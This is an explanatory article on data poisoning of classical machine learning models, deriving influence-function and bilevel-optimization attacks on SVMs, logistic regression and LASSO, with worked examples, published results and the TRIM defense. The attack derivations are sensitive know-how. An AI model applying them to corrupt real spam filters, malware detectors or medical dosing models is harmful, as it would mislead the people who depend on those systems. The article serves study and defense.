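# Data poisoning attacks built with influence functions and bilevel optimization

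## Data poisoning as a two-level optimization problem

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters examples so that a model trained on the data makes errors the attacker wants. Evasion, the other common way to fool a model, alters the inputs to a model that has already been trained.

Some poisoning is crude. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, built to learn language from its users, picked up offensive statements from them. Extremists submitted mislabeled pictures to spoil Google's image search. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, counts both as poisoning that has happened in practice.

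A more calculated kind of attack appeared in 2012, when Biggio, Nelson and Laskov published *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. They calculated how a trained model's error changes when one training example changes slightly, then moved the example in the direction that raised the error fastest. Statisticians had used a version of this derivative, called the influence function, since the 1970s to measure how much a single observation can shift an estimate.

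### Training, and where the attacker gets in

A predictive model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, written together as θ. Each training example z pairs an input x, such as the pixels of an image or the word counts of an email, with a label y, such as "spam". A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on z. Training means searching for the θ that minimizes the average loss over all the training examples.

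Every example contributes a term to that average, so anyone who can supply an example can change where the minimum lies. The victim is the model under attack together with its training procedure, and a poisoned point is an example that the attacker has added or altered.

Attackers can often supply training examples easily. Biggio and colleagues point out that an attacker usually cannot edit an existing training database but can contribute to the next one, since security firms collect malware for training from the web and from decoy machines. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes passive attacks, in which the attacker leaves corrupted data on the web for a scraper to collect, from active attacks, in which the attacker sends it directly to a chatbot, a spam filter or a store of user profiles. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms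 with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) cites PDFRate, an online malware detector that let users confirm or dispute its classifications, as a service that a malicious user could gradually poison with false feedback.

### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the error on ordinary test data as a whole, for example until a spam filter is useless to everyone. A targeted attack aims to change the predictions on a few chosen test examples and leave the rest of the model's behavior intact. The US standards institute's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) classifies the first as an availability breakdown and the second as an integrity violation. For problems with more than two classes, Muñoz-González and colleagues also distinguish attackers who want any error from those who want a specific one, such as the victim model reading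 handwritten 8s as 3s. Backdoor attacks, which plant a response to a special pattern, form a separate family because the attacker must also insert that pattern into the test inputs.

The poison budget, ε, is the number of points the attacker controls as a fraction of the training data. Some papers divide by the number of clean points, and others by the total number of points the victim trains on, including the poisoned ones. Adding 20 poisoned points to 100 clean ones is a budget of 20% under the first definition and 16.7% under the second.

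Attackers also vary in how much control they have over the labels. In the most permissive setting, the attacker chooses both the inputs and the labels. If people or trusted software assign the labels, the attacker can choose only the inputs, and must pick ones that will receive the intended labels. Clean-label attacks work within this limit by using poisoned points that look correctly labeled to a human. Conversely, an attacker may flip labels and leave the inputs unchanged. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats both kinds of attack as bounded perturbations and contrasts them with a broader threat model where the attacker may replace training points entirely.

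Much of the literature assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the clean training data, the type of model and the training procedure. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, call full knowledge of the learning algorithm "a strong assumption". Researchers usually defend it as a worst case, since a system that withstands an attacker who knows everything should withstand a real one. An attacker who knows less can train a surrogate model, design the poisoned points on it, and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also damage the victim model. Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the algorithm but has to collect similar data from one who has the data, perhaps because it is public, but has to guess the algorithm.

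In describing what an attacker knows, Cinà and colleagues also specify whether the attacker already has the test examples to be misclassified, which earlier papers had left implicit. This matters because an attack designed around one photograph of a dog should not be expected to work on another photograph of the same dog.

### The two-level problem

With a goal, a budget and a state of knowledge in hand, the attacker faces a well-defined problem. Let P be the set of poisoned points, and let T(θ) be the average loss on test data of a model with parameters θ. The attacker's task is to

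choose P to maximize T(θ(P)),

where θ(P) is the θ that minimizes F(θ, P) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(z; θ),

and the sum runs over the clean data and P together, n points in all. This is a bilevel optimization problem: the objective of the outer problem depends on the solution of an inner one, and the inner problem here is the victim's own training. The attacker has no direct hold on θ. Changing P changes F, the change in F moves its minimum, and only that movement affects the test loss.

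Attackers rarely have the real test data, so they measure T on a validation set of their own. Since they tune the poison on that set, the damage they measure there is a biased estimate of the damage elsewhere. They usually care about the error rate, but they maximize a loss instead because the error rate changes in jumps and has no useful derivative. The loss can rise with little change in the error rate. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, attacked a spam classifier with budgets from 5% to 20% of the clean training set. As the budget grew, the loss that their attack maximized, summed over the clean data, rose from about 908 to 998, while the drop in test accuracy only grew from 0.26 to 0.27.

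The other goals require only small changes to the outer objective. For a targeted attack, the attacker relabels the chosen test examples with the desired wrong answers and minimizes the loss on them, so both levels are minimizations. Mei and Zhu let the attacker aim for a particular set of parameters and add an effort penalty that grows with the distance between the poisoned data and the original. They reason that an attacker trying to avoid detection prefers few and small changes.

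Researchers still use this formulation. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026), which covers faster methods for bilevel problems in general, uses poisoning of image data as one of its tests.

Searching for a poisoned point by trial and error takes a lot of computation, because measuring each candidate's effect on the test loss requires a full training run of the victim model, and an input with 784 pixels can be changed in 784 directions. The attacker instead needs to compute the gradient of the test loss with respect to all 784 pixels from a single trained model.

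### Deriving the influence gradient

Take one poisoned point with input x and label y, and let only x vary. The trained parameters are then a function θ(x). The difficulty is that nobody can write this function down, since it is defined as the outcome of an optimization. Its derivative is nevertheless within reach, because the outcome satisfies an equation. At a minimum of the training loss the gradient is zero:

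∇θ F(θ(x), x) = 0.

This holds for every x, provided the victim retrains each time. Both sides therefore stay equal as x moves, and so do their derivatives with respect to x. On the left, x enters twice: through the parameters, and directly through the poisoned point's own loss, which carries the weight 1/n in the average. The chain rule gives

H · dθ/dx + (1/n) M = 0.

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. M is the mixed derivative of the poisoned point's loss, taken once with respect to θ and once with respect to x; it records how the point's pull on the parameters changes as its input changes. If H has an inverse,

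dθ/dx = −(1/n) H⁻¹ M.

Write g for the gradient of the test loss with respect to the parameters. One more use of the chain rule gives the influence gradient, the derivative of the test loss with respect to the training input:

dT/dx = −(1/n) gᵀ H⁻¹ M.

The factors apply from right to left. M gives the change in the point's loss gradient when its input changes slightly. H⁻¹ converts that into a change in the parameters, which is smaller in directions where the training loss curves more sharply, and g converts the parameter change into a change in test loss. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes the middle factor as the resistance of the other training points. This resistance is weak in directions where the training data vary little, so a poisoned point can move the parameters far in those directions.

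Koh and Liang derive the formula using a statistical approach. They shift a small amount of weight from the original training point to a slightly altered copy, calculate how the minimum changes, and then take the limit as the alteration shrinks to zero. The earlier attacks start, as above, from the equation that the minimum satisfies. This equation is the simplest case of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations and inequalities that hold at the solution of a constrained optimization problem. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the influence attack and the original attack on support vector machines approach the derivative differently, but both arrive at the inverse Hessian.

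Papers differ in how they handle the factor 1/n. Koh and Liang leave it out of the equation that defines the influence of a perturbation but include it in the expression they compute. If the training loss is written as a sum, the Hessian is n times larger, so no separate factor is needed. An attacker choosing a direction can ignore the factor or absorb it into the step size, but needs it to predict how much damage a given change will do.

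The attack itself is a loop. In the version that Muñoz-González and colleagues set out, the attacker typically starts from a copy of a training example with its label changed, then

1. trains the model on the clean data plus the poisoned point;
2. computes the influence gradient at the trained parameters;
3. moves the input a short step along the gradient;
4. if the step has left the set of permitted inputs, projects the point back onto it.

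The loop ends when a round raises the validation loss by less than a small threshold. With several poisoned points, the attacker updates them one at a time, holding the others fixed, and cycles through the set more than once.

### What the derivation takes for granted

θ(x) is a function only if the training loss has a unique minimum. This can be proved for some models. Costa and colleagues prove it for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, when the victim adds the usual penalty λ‖θ‖² on large parameters to a training loss written as a sum. The penalty makes the curvature at least 2λ in every direction, so the loss has exactly one minimum and its Hessian is always invertible.

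The derivation also assumes that the victim's training reaches that minimum, where the training gradient is zero, but real training stops when the gradient is merely small. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that with loose stopping rules, the attacker's computed gradient may not be precise enough to use. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), which derives the same gradient for a problem where the victim also tunes its penalty, notes that the method requires training to run all the way to the stationary point. Each round of the loop therefore takes a lot of computation.

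The loss must also be twice differentiable. The loss function of a support vector machine has a corner, so attacks on that model need extra care. The input must be continuous too, because a derivative with respect to the presence or absence of a word has no direct meaning. For discrete data, Koh and Liang replace the mixed derivative with the point's loss gradient after the change minus its loss gradient before.

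Finally, the formula describes only small changes in x, because it gives the slope at the current x but not how that slope changes farther away. Deep networks meet almost none of these conditions exactly, and research since 2019 has shown how misleading influence gradients can be for such networks.

### Computing it without the inverse

Evaluating the formula directly requires the full Hessian, which is impractical to build for a large model. A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, so a model with a million parameters needs a trillion entries, or about four terabytes at 32-bit precision. Koh and Liang estimate that forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, where n is the number of training points.

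The way out is to notice that the attacker never needs H⁻¹ by itself, only the product of H⁻¹ with the test gradient g. Call that product v. It solves the linear system

H v = g,

and once v is known, the influence gradient is −(1/n) vᵀM. The order of work matters here. Solving for dθ/dx first would mean a separate linear system for every coordinate of the input. Solving for v first means one system in total, and the same v then serves every poisoned point in the training set.

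A solver can handle this system without the entries of H if it can multiply H by any vector u. The Hessian-vector product Hu is the rate at which the training gradient changes as θ moves in the direction u. It can be approximated by computing the gradient at θ + hu for a small h, subtracting the gradient at θ, and dividing by h. Automatic differentiation computes Hu exactly, in about the time an ordinary gradient takes. The product with M can be computed the same way.

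Conjugate gradients solves a linear system using only products of H with a vector. It minimizes the quadratic function ½ tᵀHt − gᵀt, whose minimum is at t = H⁻¹g, and chooses each direction so that the new step doesn't undo the progress of earlier ones. In exact arithmetic it needs at most p steps, and far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each step takes on the order of np operations, as does one pass over the data. When that is too slow, Koh and Liang replace the full Hessian at each step with that of one randomly drawn training example, and average several runs to reduce the noise.

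All of this makes the slope practical to compute at a given set of trained parameters, but the attacker still has to retrain the model to get new parameters each time the poisoned point moves.

### A worked example

A model with one parameter can illustrate every part of the two-level problem. It predicts y as θx, and its loss on a point is ½(θx − y)². The clean training data are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the test point is (1, 1). Without poison, the victim learns θ = 1, which fits these points exactly, so the test loss is zero.

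The attacker adds one point with the label −1 and chooses its input x. Least squares has an explicit solution, here θ(x) = (5 − x)/(5 + x²), so we can check the influence gradient against the exact gradient.

Start at x = 1. The trained slope is 4/6 = 0.667 and the test loss is ½(0.667 − 1)² = 0.056. For the gradient:

- the test gradient g is 0.667 − 1 = −0.333;
- the Hessian H is the average of the squared inputs, (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2;
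- the mixed derivative M is 2θx − y = 1.333 + 1 = 2.333.

With n = 3, the influence gradient is −(1/3) × (−0.333) × (1/2) × 2.333 = 0.130. It is positive, so the attacker should move the point to the right.

Suppose the attacker moves the point to x = 1.5. The gradient predicts a test loss of 0.056 + 0.5 × 0.130 = 0.120. Retraining gives θ = 0.483 and an actual loss of 0.134. The gradient correctly predicts that the loss increases, but the predicted loss is about a tenth too low because the slope rises from 0.130 to 0.175 as the point moves. Omitting the factor 1/n would leave the direction of the step unchanged but raise the predicted loss to 0.250.

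Further out the picture changes:

| Input x of the poisoned point | Trained slope θ | Test loss | Influence gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.48 | 1.048 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.056 | 0.130 |
| 1.5 | 0.483 | 0.134 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.173 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.033 |
| 10.5 | −0.048 | 0.549 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.009 | 0.510 | about −0.0001 |

The test loss peaks near x = 10.5, more than five times the largest clean input. This kind of regression weights each point by its squared input, and at the peak the poisoned point has 96% of the total weight. Beyond the peak the loss falls slightly, because a line from the origin to a very distant point at height −1 is almost flat.

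The first row of the table shows a local maximum where gradient ascent can get stuck. The test loss is zero at x = 0, where the poisoned point has no effect on the slope, and at x = −1, where the point lies on the clean line. Between these two values, the loss peaks at 0.001. An attacker who starts there and follows the gradient in small steps stops at that peak, where the loss is more than 400 times smaller than at x = 10.5. An attacker who starts to the left of −1 keeps moving left, and the loss approaches 0.5.

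The outer problem here is not concave, even though the inner one is convex. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) states that the poisoning problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known that solves every case, and that it is non-convex even when the classifier's loss is convex. Gradient ascent finds a local maximum, with no guarantee that it is close to the global one.

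Costa and colleagues tried to get such a guarantee for logistic regression. They first ran a local solver from five random starts on eight datasets. The largest drop in mean accuracy was 0.29, on a task of detecting counterfeit banknotes, with a budget of 20% of the clean data. On seven of the datasets, all five starts together took less than a second on average. They then gave a global solver an hour for each of 128 runs, covering the eight datasets, four budgets and four versions of the method, but it never proved that it had found the best attack. Their improved formulation did give an upper bound on the damage, but this was between 4.2% and 78.3% above the best attack found, so for some datasets the worst possible attack could be much more harmful than any they found.

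The example also shows why the range of allowed inputs matters to both attackers and defenders. If the victim rejects anything outside the range of its clean inputs, 1 to 2, the attacker can achieve at most 0.222, about 40% of the unrestricted peak. Biggio and colleagues had to impose a similar limit because, against a linear support vector machine, the error has no upper bound and the attack point would otherwise keep moving outward indefinitely. Costa and colleagues scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and keep the poisoned points within the same range. A point within these limits can still combine feature values that never occur together in clean data, and Costa and colleagues suggest that such combinations may give poisoned points much of their influence.

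## 2012–2015: Attacks on support vector machines and logistic regression

Before 2012, researchers mostly designed poisoning attacks by hand, using an insight into how one particular learner worked. For example, a statistical spam filter learns which words tend to appear in spam, so an attacker who sends spam full of ordinary words can make legitimate mail containing those words look suspicious. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. A more focused version of the attack stopped people from receiving particular emails. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like, so that it missed later attacks, and developed a defense.

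An attacker can often predict how a bad training example will affect a simple learner. For example, some anomaly detectors average their training data and flag anything far from the average, so a few well-placed points can shift that average. The effect is harder to predict for a support vector machine (SVM), because its parameters are the solution to a constrained optimization problem in which most training points have no effect. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues worked out how poisoned training data changes that solution.

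### Three kinds of training point

An SVM for two classes, labeled +1 and −1, computes a score f(x) = wᵀx + b and predicts its sign. It should not only get each training point right but do so with room to spare, meaning that y·f(x) is at least 1. A point that falls short incurs the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). Training minimizes

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

The first term favors a wide margin, the strip around the boundary where the score lies between −1 and 1. The constant C sets the weight of the penalty for violating the margin.

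At the minimum, w is a weighted sum of the training points, w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. The weights αᵢ, called dual variables, lie between 0 and C. Let gᵢ = yᵢ f(xᵢ) − 1 be the clearance of point i. The KKT conditions tie each point's weight to its clearance:

- a reserve point has g > 0 and α = 0;
- a margin point has g = 0 and α somewhere between 0 and C;
- an error point has g < 0 and α = C.

The intercept b adds one more condition, Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0. Only points on or inside the margin have a nonzero α, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a chapter that extends the 2012 attack. Deleting a reserve point, which has α = 0, would not change the model.

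### How the boundary responds to a poisoned point

The attacker adds a point x_c with a fixed label y_c and tries to maximize the total hinge loss on a validation set. The label is wrong for the region where x_c starts, so x_c is normally an error point at first, with α_c = C.

Now let x_c move a little. The reserve points keep α = 0 and the error points keep α = C. Only b and the α values of the margin points can respond, and they must do so in a way that keeps every margin point exactly on the margin. Write Q_ij for yᵢ yⱼ xᵢᵀxⱼ, and let the subscript s pick out the margin points. Differentiating the two equalities among the KKT conditions gives

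Q_ss dα_s + y_s db + α_c dQ_sc = 0,

y_sᵀ dα_s = 0.

This is a linear system with one unknown for each margin point and one for b. With r = Q_ss⁻¹ y_s and ζ = y_sᵀr, its solution is

db = −(α_c/ζ) rᵀ dQ_sc,

dα_s = −α_c (Q_ss⁻¹ − r rᵀ/ζ) dQ_sc.

The change in the validation loss follows by the chain rule:

dL = −Σ_k (Q_ks dα_s + y_k db + α_c dQ_kc),

where k runs over the validation points that currently incur hinge loss. The first two terms carry the effect of the victim's readjustment. The third is direct, since the poisoned point is itself part of the sum that makes up w. The minus sign is there because the loss rises when the clearance falls. The final equation in the 2012 paper omits it, and anyone who implemented that line as printed would move the point the wrong way.

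A small example illustrates the system. Take C = 1 and three clean points in the plane: (1, 0) and (0, 0) with the label +1, and (−1, 0) with the label −1. The attacker adds a point at (0.5, s) with the label −1. For moderate s, training gives w = (1, −s) and b = 0. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) lie on the margin with α = 0.75 each, and the other two are error points. Raising the poisoned point from s = 0 to s = 1 turns the boundary by 45 degrees. Moving it slightly left or right leaves the boundary unchanged, because the two margin points fix the horizontal weight at 1 and their α values adjust to compensate.

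For a linear SVM, this is the influence gradient in other notation. An error point contributes C(1 − y_c(wᵀx_c + b)) to the training loss, and the mixed derivative M of that term with respect to w and x_c is −C y_c times the identity matrix. The penalty ½‖w‖² contributes an identity matrix to the Hessian H. The hinge loss adds curvature only at its corner, where the margin points lie and act as hard constraints. The product −H⁻¹M therefore reduces to C y_c times a projection that removes the directions along differences between margin points, because w can't move in those directions.

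This helps explain the damage a single point did in the paper's experiments on handwritten digits. The victim model was trained on 100 clean images of 784 pixels each. Those images could block at most 99 directions, leaving hundreds in which one poisoned image could move the weights freely.

### Why the steps have to be small

The linear system holds only while no point moves from one of the three sets to another. In the example, the α values of the two margin points rise as the poisoned point moves right, and they reach the cap C when its horizontal coordinate reaches 1. Both margin points then become error points, and the horizontal weight starts to change, which a gradient computed at 0.5 does not predict. If the poisoned point moves up instead, the boundary tilts until the point itself lands on the margin at about s = 1.22. Moving it higher swings the boundary part of the way back.

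Biggio and colleagues dealt with this by taking many tiny steps of fixed length. They could not easily calculate the longest step that would leave the sets intact, and the usual method of trying several step lengths would have meant re-solving the SVM after large changes, which takes a lot of computation. After a tiny step, an incremental SVM solver can update the previous solution instead of starting again. They also warned that if the attack starts from a mislabeled copy too close to the class whose label it now carries, that copy may become a reserve point. Its α is then zero, so the gradient vanishes and the attack stalls.

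The method also works for SVMs with curved boundaries. These replace the inner product xᵢᵀxⱼ with a kernel K(xᵢ, xⱼ), which equals an inner product in some larger feature space. The poisoned point enters the gradient only through the derivative of K(xᵢ, x_c) with respect to x_c, which is

- xᵢ for the linear kernel;
- p(xᵢᵀx_c + R)ᵖ⁻¹ xᵢ for the polynomial kernel (xᵢᵀx_c + R)ᵖ;
- γ K(xᵢ, x_c)(xᵢ − x_c) for the radial basis function (RBF) kernel exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x_c‖²/2).

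The attacker can therefore adjust the input itself. Earlier attacks on kernel methods produced points in the feature space, which an attacker has no practical way to turn back into an email or an image.

### One poisoned digit in a hundred

The first experiment used two Gaussian clouds in the plane, centered at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with 25 training points and 500 validation points per class. With only two dimensions, Biggio and colleagues could retrain the SVM for every position of the poisoned point, map the whole error surface, and check where the gradient moved the point. With the linear kernel, the point moved to a corner of the permitted square. With the RBF kernel, it reached a good local maximum of the hinge loss, where the classification error was also the highest in the area.

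The second experiment used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset in three pairings: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. Each linear SVM trained on 100 images, and the attacker tuned the poisoned image on 500 validation images. Adding that one image, about 1% of the training data, raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The error was much lower at the attack's first iteration, when the poisoned image was just a mislabeled copy, as in a plain label flip. As the attack continued, the foot of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, and the 4 gained a rounded smear like the outline of a 0.

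These figures come from individual example runs in the paper. When Biggio and colleagues averaged over many random draws, the error grew steadily as they added poisoned points, but it varied a lot between draws, which they attributed to the small samples. An SVM trained on 100 images is also easy to attack. The experiment shows that a computed point can do far more harm than a random mislabeled one, but it provides little evidence about attacks on models with thousands of training examples.

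Biggio and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their attack. The attacker must control the label of the injected point, but a spammer, for example, can't make recipients file a message as legitimate. The attacker also needs full knowledge of the training data, which they called generally unrealistic. They did not compute a joint step for several points at once, and they had no method for choosing the best examples to start from. The attack also produces only feature values. For a digit, those values form the image itself, but for an email, someone still has to write a message that produces them.

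### Replacing the victim's training with its KKT conditions

The algebra above is specific to SVMs, but Mei and Zhu showed in 2015 that the same approach works for any learner whose training problem is convex and regular, provided that the attacker changes continuous quantities. They came to it from machine teaching, which Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. A poisoning attacker faces the same problem but intends harm.

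Their method removes the inner optimization altogether. In its place they put its KKT conditions, whose equalities form a system of equations linking the data D to the parameters θ and to the multipliers that go with any constraints. The implicit function theorem then supplies the derivative. If the matrix J of derivatives of these equations with respect to the unknowns has full rank, the unknowns are locally a function of the data, and their derivative is

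−J⁻¹ × (the derivative of the equations with respect to D).

When training has no constraints, the only KKT condition is that the training gradient is zero. J is then the Hessian, the other factor is the mixed derivative, and the result is the dθ/dx in the influence gradient. Constraints only add rows and columns to J. Two years later, Koh and Liang made the connection explicit, writing that these papers worked from the KKT conditions "without considering influence" but that the results are equivalent for continuous data.

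Mei and Zhu's attacker steers the victim toward chosen parameters θ* and incurs a penalty for changing the data. This alters only the outer part of the calculation. θ − θ* replaces the test gradient g, and the penalty adds a term λ(x − x₀) that pulls each point back toward its original position x₀.

For the SVM, they simplified the calculation by taking J to be the identity matrix, so that moving an input by dx moves w by αᵢ yᵢ dx. This is correct for error points if no margin points readjust in response. In general, it omits that readjustment, which Biggio and colleagues compute by solving a linear system.

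### The gradient for logistic regression

Logistic regression assigns the label y the probability σ(m), where m = yθᵀx is the margin of the point and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A confident correct prediction has a large positive m. The loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), is smooth everywhere, so the attacker doesn't have to handle anything like the SVM's three sets.

The gradient of the loss with respect to θ is −yσ(−m)x. Differentiating once more, this time with respect to x, gives the mixed derivative:

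M = −yσ(−m) I + σ(m)σ(−m) x θᵀ.

The product rule produces two terms because x appears twice in −yσ(−m)x, once directly and once through m. Directly, x sets the direction in which the point pulls the parameters, and through m it sets the strength of the pull, σ(−m). The first term of M comes from changing the direction while the strength stays constant, and the second comes from changing the strength while the direction stays constant.

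For the full gradient the attacker also needs the Hessian. If the victim adds a penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² to the summed loss and divides the total by n, it is

H = (1/n) [Σ σ(mᵢ)σ(−mᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ + μI].

(In the paper's version of this matrix the symbol λ, which is the price of the attacker's changes, appears where the victim's μ belongs.) Let g be the gradient of the test loss, which is the average of −yσ(−m)x over the test points, and let v = H⁻¹g as before. The influence gradient −(1/n)vᵀM becomes, written as a column,

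dT/dx = (1/n) [yσ(−m) v − σ(m)σ(−m)(vᵀx) θ].

So every poisoned point moves within the plane spanned by v and θ. The first part of the movement pushes a point labeled +1 along v and a point labeled −1 against it, which aligns the point's effect on the model with the direction that raises the test loss. The second part changes the margin m. If the point is already harmful (y·vᵀx > 0), this part lowers m, which increases the victim's error on the point and strengthens the point's effect on the model.

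The balance between the two terms depends on m. At m = 0, the coefficients σ(−m) and σ(m)σ(−m) are 0.5 and 0.25. At m = −4, where the point is badly misclassified, they are 0.98 and 0.018. The point's pull on the model is already near full strength, so almost all of the remaining gain comes from changing the direction of that pull. At m = 4, where the victim model confidently predicts the point's label, both coefficients are about 0.018. The gradient is then tiny, which is one reason to start from a mislabeled copy.

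### Wine, spam and lake ice

Mei and Zhu tested the method on three invented goals. The first was to make an SVM trained on 1,600 wines judge quality by alcohol alone. The second was to make a spam filter, trained by logistic regression on 4,601 emails, ignore the word "credit". The attack achieved both goals with smaller changes to the data than simpler methods made. Half the squared changes to the features, weighted by λ, came to 370 for the wines and 232 for the emails, compared with 515 and 390 for the simpler methods. In both cases the attack mainly edited the one relevant feature. For example, it raised the frequency of "credit" in legitimate mail and lowered it in spam.

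This attacker could edit the features of every training example, though, and the reported results are distances to the target and effort, not test errors. The experiments show that following the gradient produces edits that approach the target with little effort, but not what someone who controls 1% or 5% of the data could achieve.

The third goal was to hide a warming trend in a record of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin stayed frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. Ordinary least squares finds a slope of about −0.1 days per year, and the attacker wanted a flat line. The best attack has an explicit formula that depends on how the attacker measures effort. If effort is the sum of squared changes, every year shifts a little. With the rounded slope, the shifts run from about 5 days fewer in 1900 to 5 days more in 2000. If effort is the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters a single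 year at the end of the record, by roughly 170 days. Both attacks flatten the fitted line, but the second would be obvious in a plot of the data.

Mei and Zhu proposed a defense in which the defender computes which data an optimal attacker would alter and has people check those data first. They also warned against borrowing methods from robust learning, as the term was commonly used then, because those methods are designed for clean training data and corrupted test data.

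### Poisoning the choice of features

Security systems often begin by discarding most of their features. For example, a detector of malicious PDF files may count more than a hundred keywords but need only some of them. A common way to choose which features to keep is LASSO, which fits a linear model with a penalty λ Σ|wⱼ| that drives many weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression penalizes the squared weights and keeps them all small, and the elastic net combines the two penalties.

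Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked all three. For the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)², their linear system has the Hessian on one side and the mixed derivative on the other, with the block for the weights equal to

M = (f(x_c) − y_c) I + x_c wᵀ.

This expression has the same two parts as the logistic version. The residual f(x_c) − y_c sets the strength of the point's pull, and x_c wᵀ describes how that strength changes as the point moves.

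LASSO adds a difficulty because |w| has a corner at zero, where its slope could be anything from −1 to 1. The attack avoids a huge search over these slopes by using the KKT conditions, which require the training gradient to be zero at the solution and so allow only one value. The published system of equations includes every feature. However, a small move of the poisoned point normally leaves the zero weights at zero, so an exact calculation would include only the features that LASSO has selected, much as the SVM system includes only the margin points.

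The test data were about 12,000 PDF files, half of them malicious, described by counts of 114 keywords. Each model was trained on 300 files. Adding 75 poisoned points, which made up 20% of the enlarged training set, raised LASSO's classification error from 2% to 20%. The errors of ridge regression and the elastic net rose slightly less. Adding copies of training points with flipped labels raised the error much less.

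The effect on the selected features appeared far earlier. Xiao and colleagues compared the top 30 features before and after poisoning with an index that is 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance, here about 8 features out of 30. For LASSO, the index fell almost to zero with less than 5% poison. Ridge was more stable, possibly because it spreads weight over many features, which reduces the influence of each training point. LASSO's result contradicts its reputation for robustness. Its penalty protects against random noise by adding some bias to reduce variance, but a poisoner adds bias deliberately.

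Xiao and colleagues also gave the attacker a separate sample of 300 files instead of the victim's own data, and found no substantial difference in the damage. That result doesn't hold for every dataset. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) constructs a LASSO problem in which a few poisoned points can push one unstable feature into the selected set. An attacker who can see the data can find that feature, but otherwise has to guess, and with high probability the selected set doesn't change.

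### Regression, and a defense that trims the data

In regression the label is a number, so the attacker can adjust it by gradient as well. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) extended the attack in this way in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. They wrote the derivative of the parameters as minus the mixed derivative times the inverse Hessian, which is again the influence formula, and showed that it reduces to the system of Xiao and colleagues. They also found that in ordinary least squares the gradient moves a poisoned point's response ever further from the line fitted to the clean data.

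They tried several versions of the attack on data about house prices, loans and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The versions differed in the starting response, in whether the attacker adjusted the response along with the features, and in whether the objective was the error on the clean training data or on a separate validation set. For LASSO on the house prices, with 20% of the training set poisoned, the mean squared errors were:

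| Starting response (scale 0 to 1) | Attacker adjusts | Objective | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − y | features | training data | 0.054 |
| 1 − y, rounded to 0 or 1 | features | training data | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | features and response | training data | 0.052 |
| 1 − y, rounded to 0 or 1 | features and response | training data | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | features and response | validation data | 0.369 |

The first row is the attack of Xiao and colleagues applied to regression. With the training data as the objective, rounding the starting response tripled the damage. Jagielski and colleagues credit much of their gain to adjusting the response, but in these rows the adjustment made almost no difference when the objective was the training data. Damage rose sharply only when the adjustment was combined with the validation objective.

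They also built a much faster attack that uses no gradients. It draws points from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, pushes their features to the extremes of the permitted range, and picks the extreme response that does the most damage. It took about a tenth of a second on the house data, while the optimized attack took five to seven minutes. The optimized attack usually did more harm, but the faster one outperformed it by 11% on the loan data with LASSO.

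With 20% poison, the predicted warfarin dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients under LASSO and by at least 151% under ridge regression. With 8% poison, the corresponding figure was 75%.

The same paper proposed a defense called TRIM. It rests on the idea that poisoned points can only do much harm if they lie far from the line that fits the clean data. If the victim expects n clean points among its training data, TRIM

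1. fits the model to a random subset of n points;
2. computes the residual of every training point under that model;
3. refits the model to the n points with the smallest residuals;
4. repeats the last two steps until the loss stops changing.

Any poisoned points that survive lie close to the fitted line and have little effect on it. Against the optimized attack, TRIM kept the error of ridge regression and LASSO at most 1% above that of the unpoisoned model on all three datasets. Older methods did much worse. On the house data, the attack multiplied ridge regression's error by 60. Huber regression, a standard technique that reduces the weight of outliers, more than tripled the poisoned model's error. A method from spam filtering that rejects training points one by one if they hurt performance raised the poisoned model's error by 18%. These methods look for outliers or single points with a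 large effect, but the poisoned points resembled the clean data.

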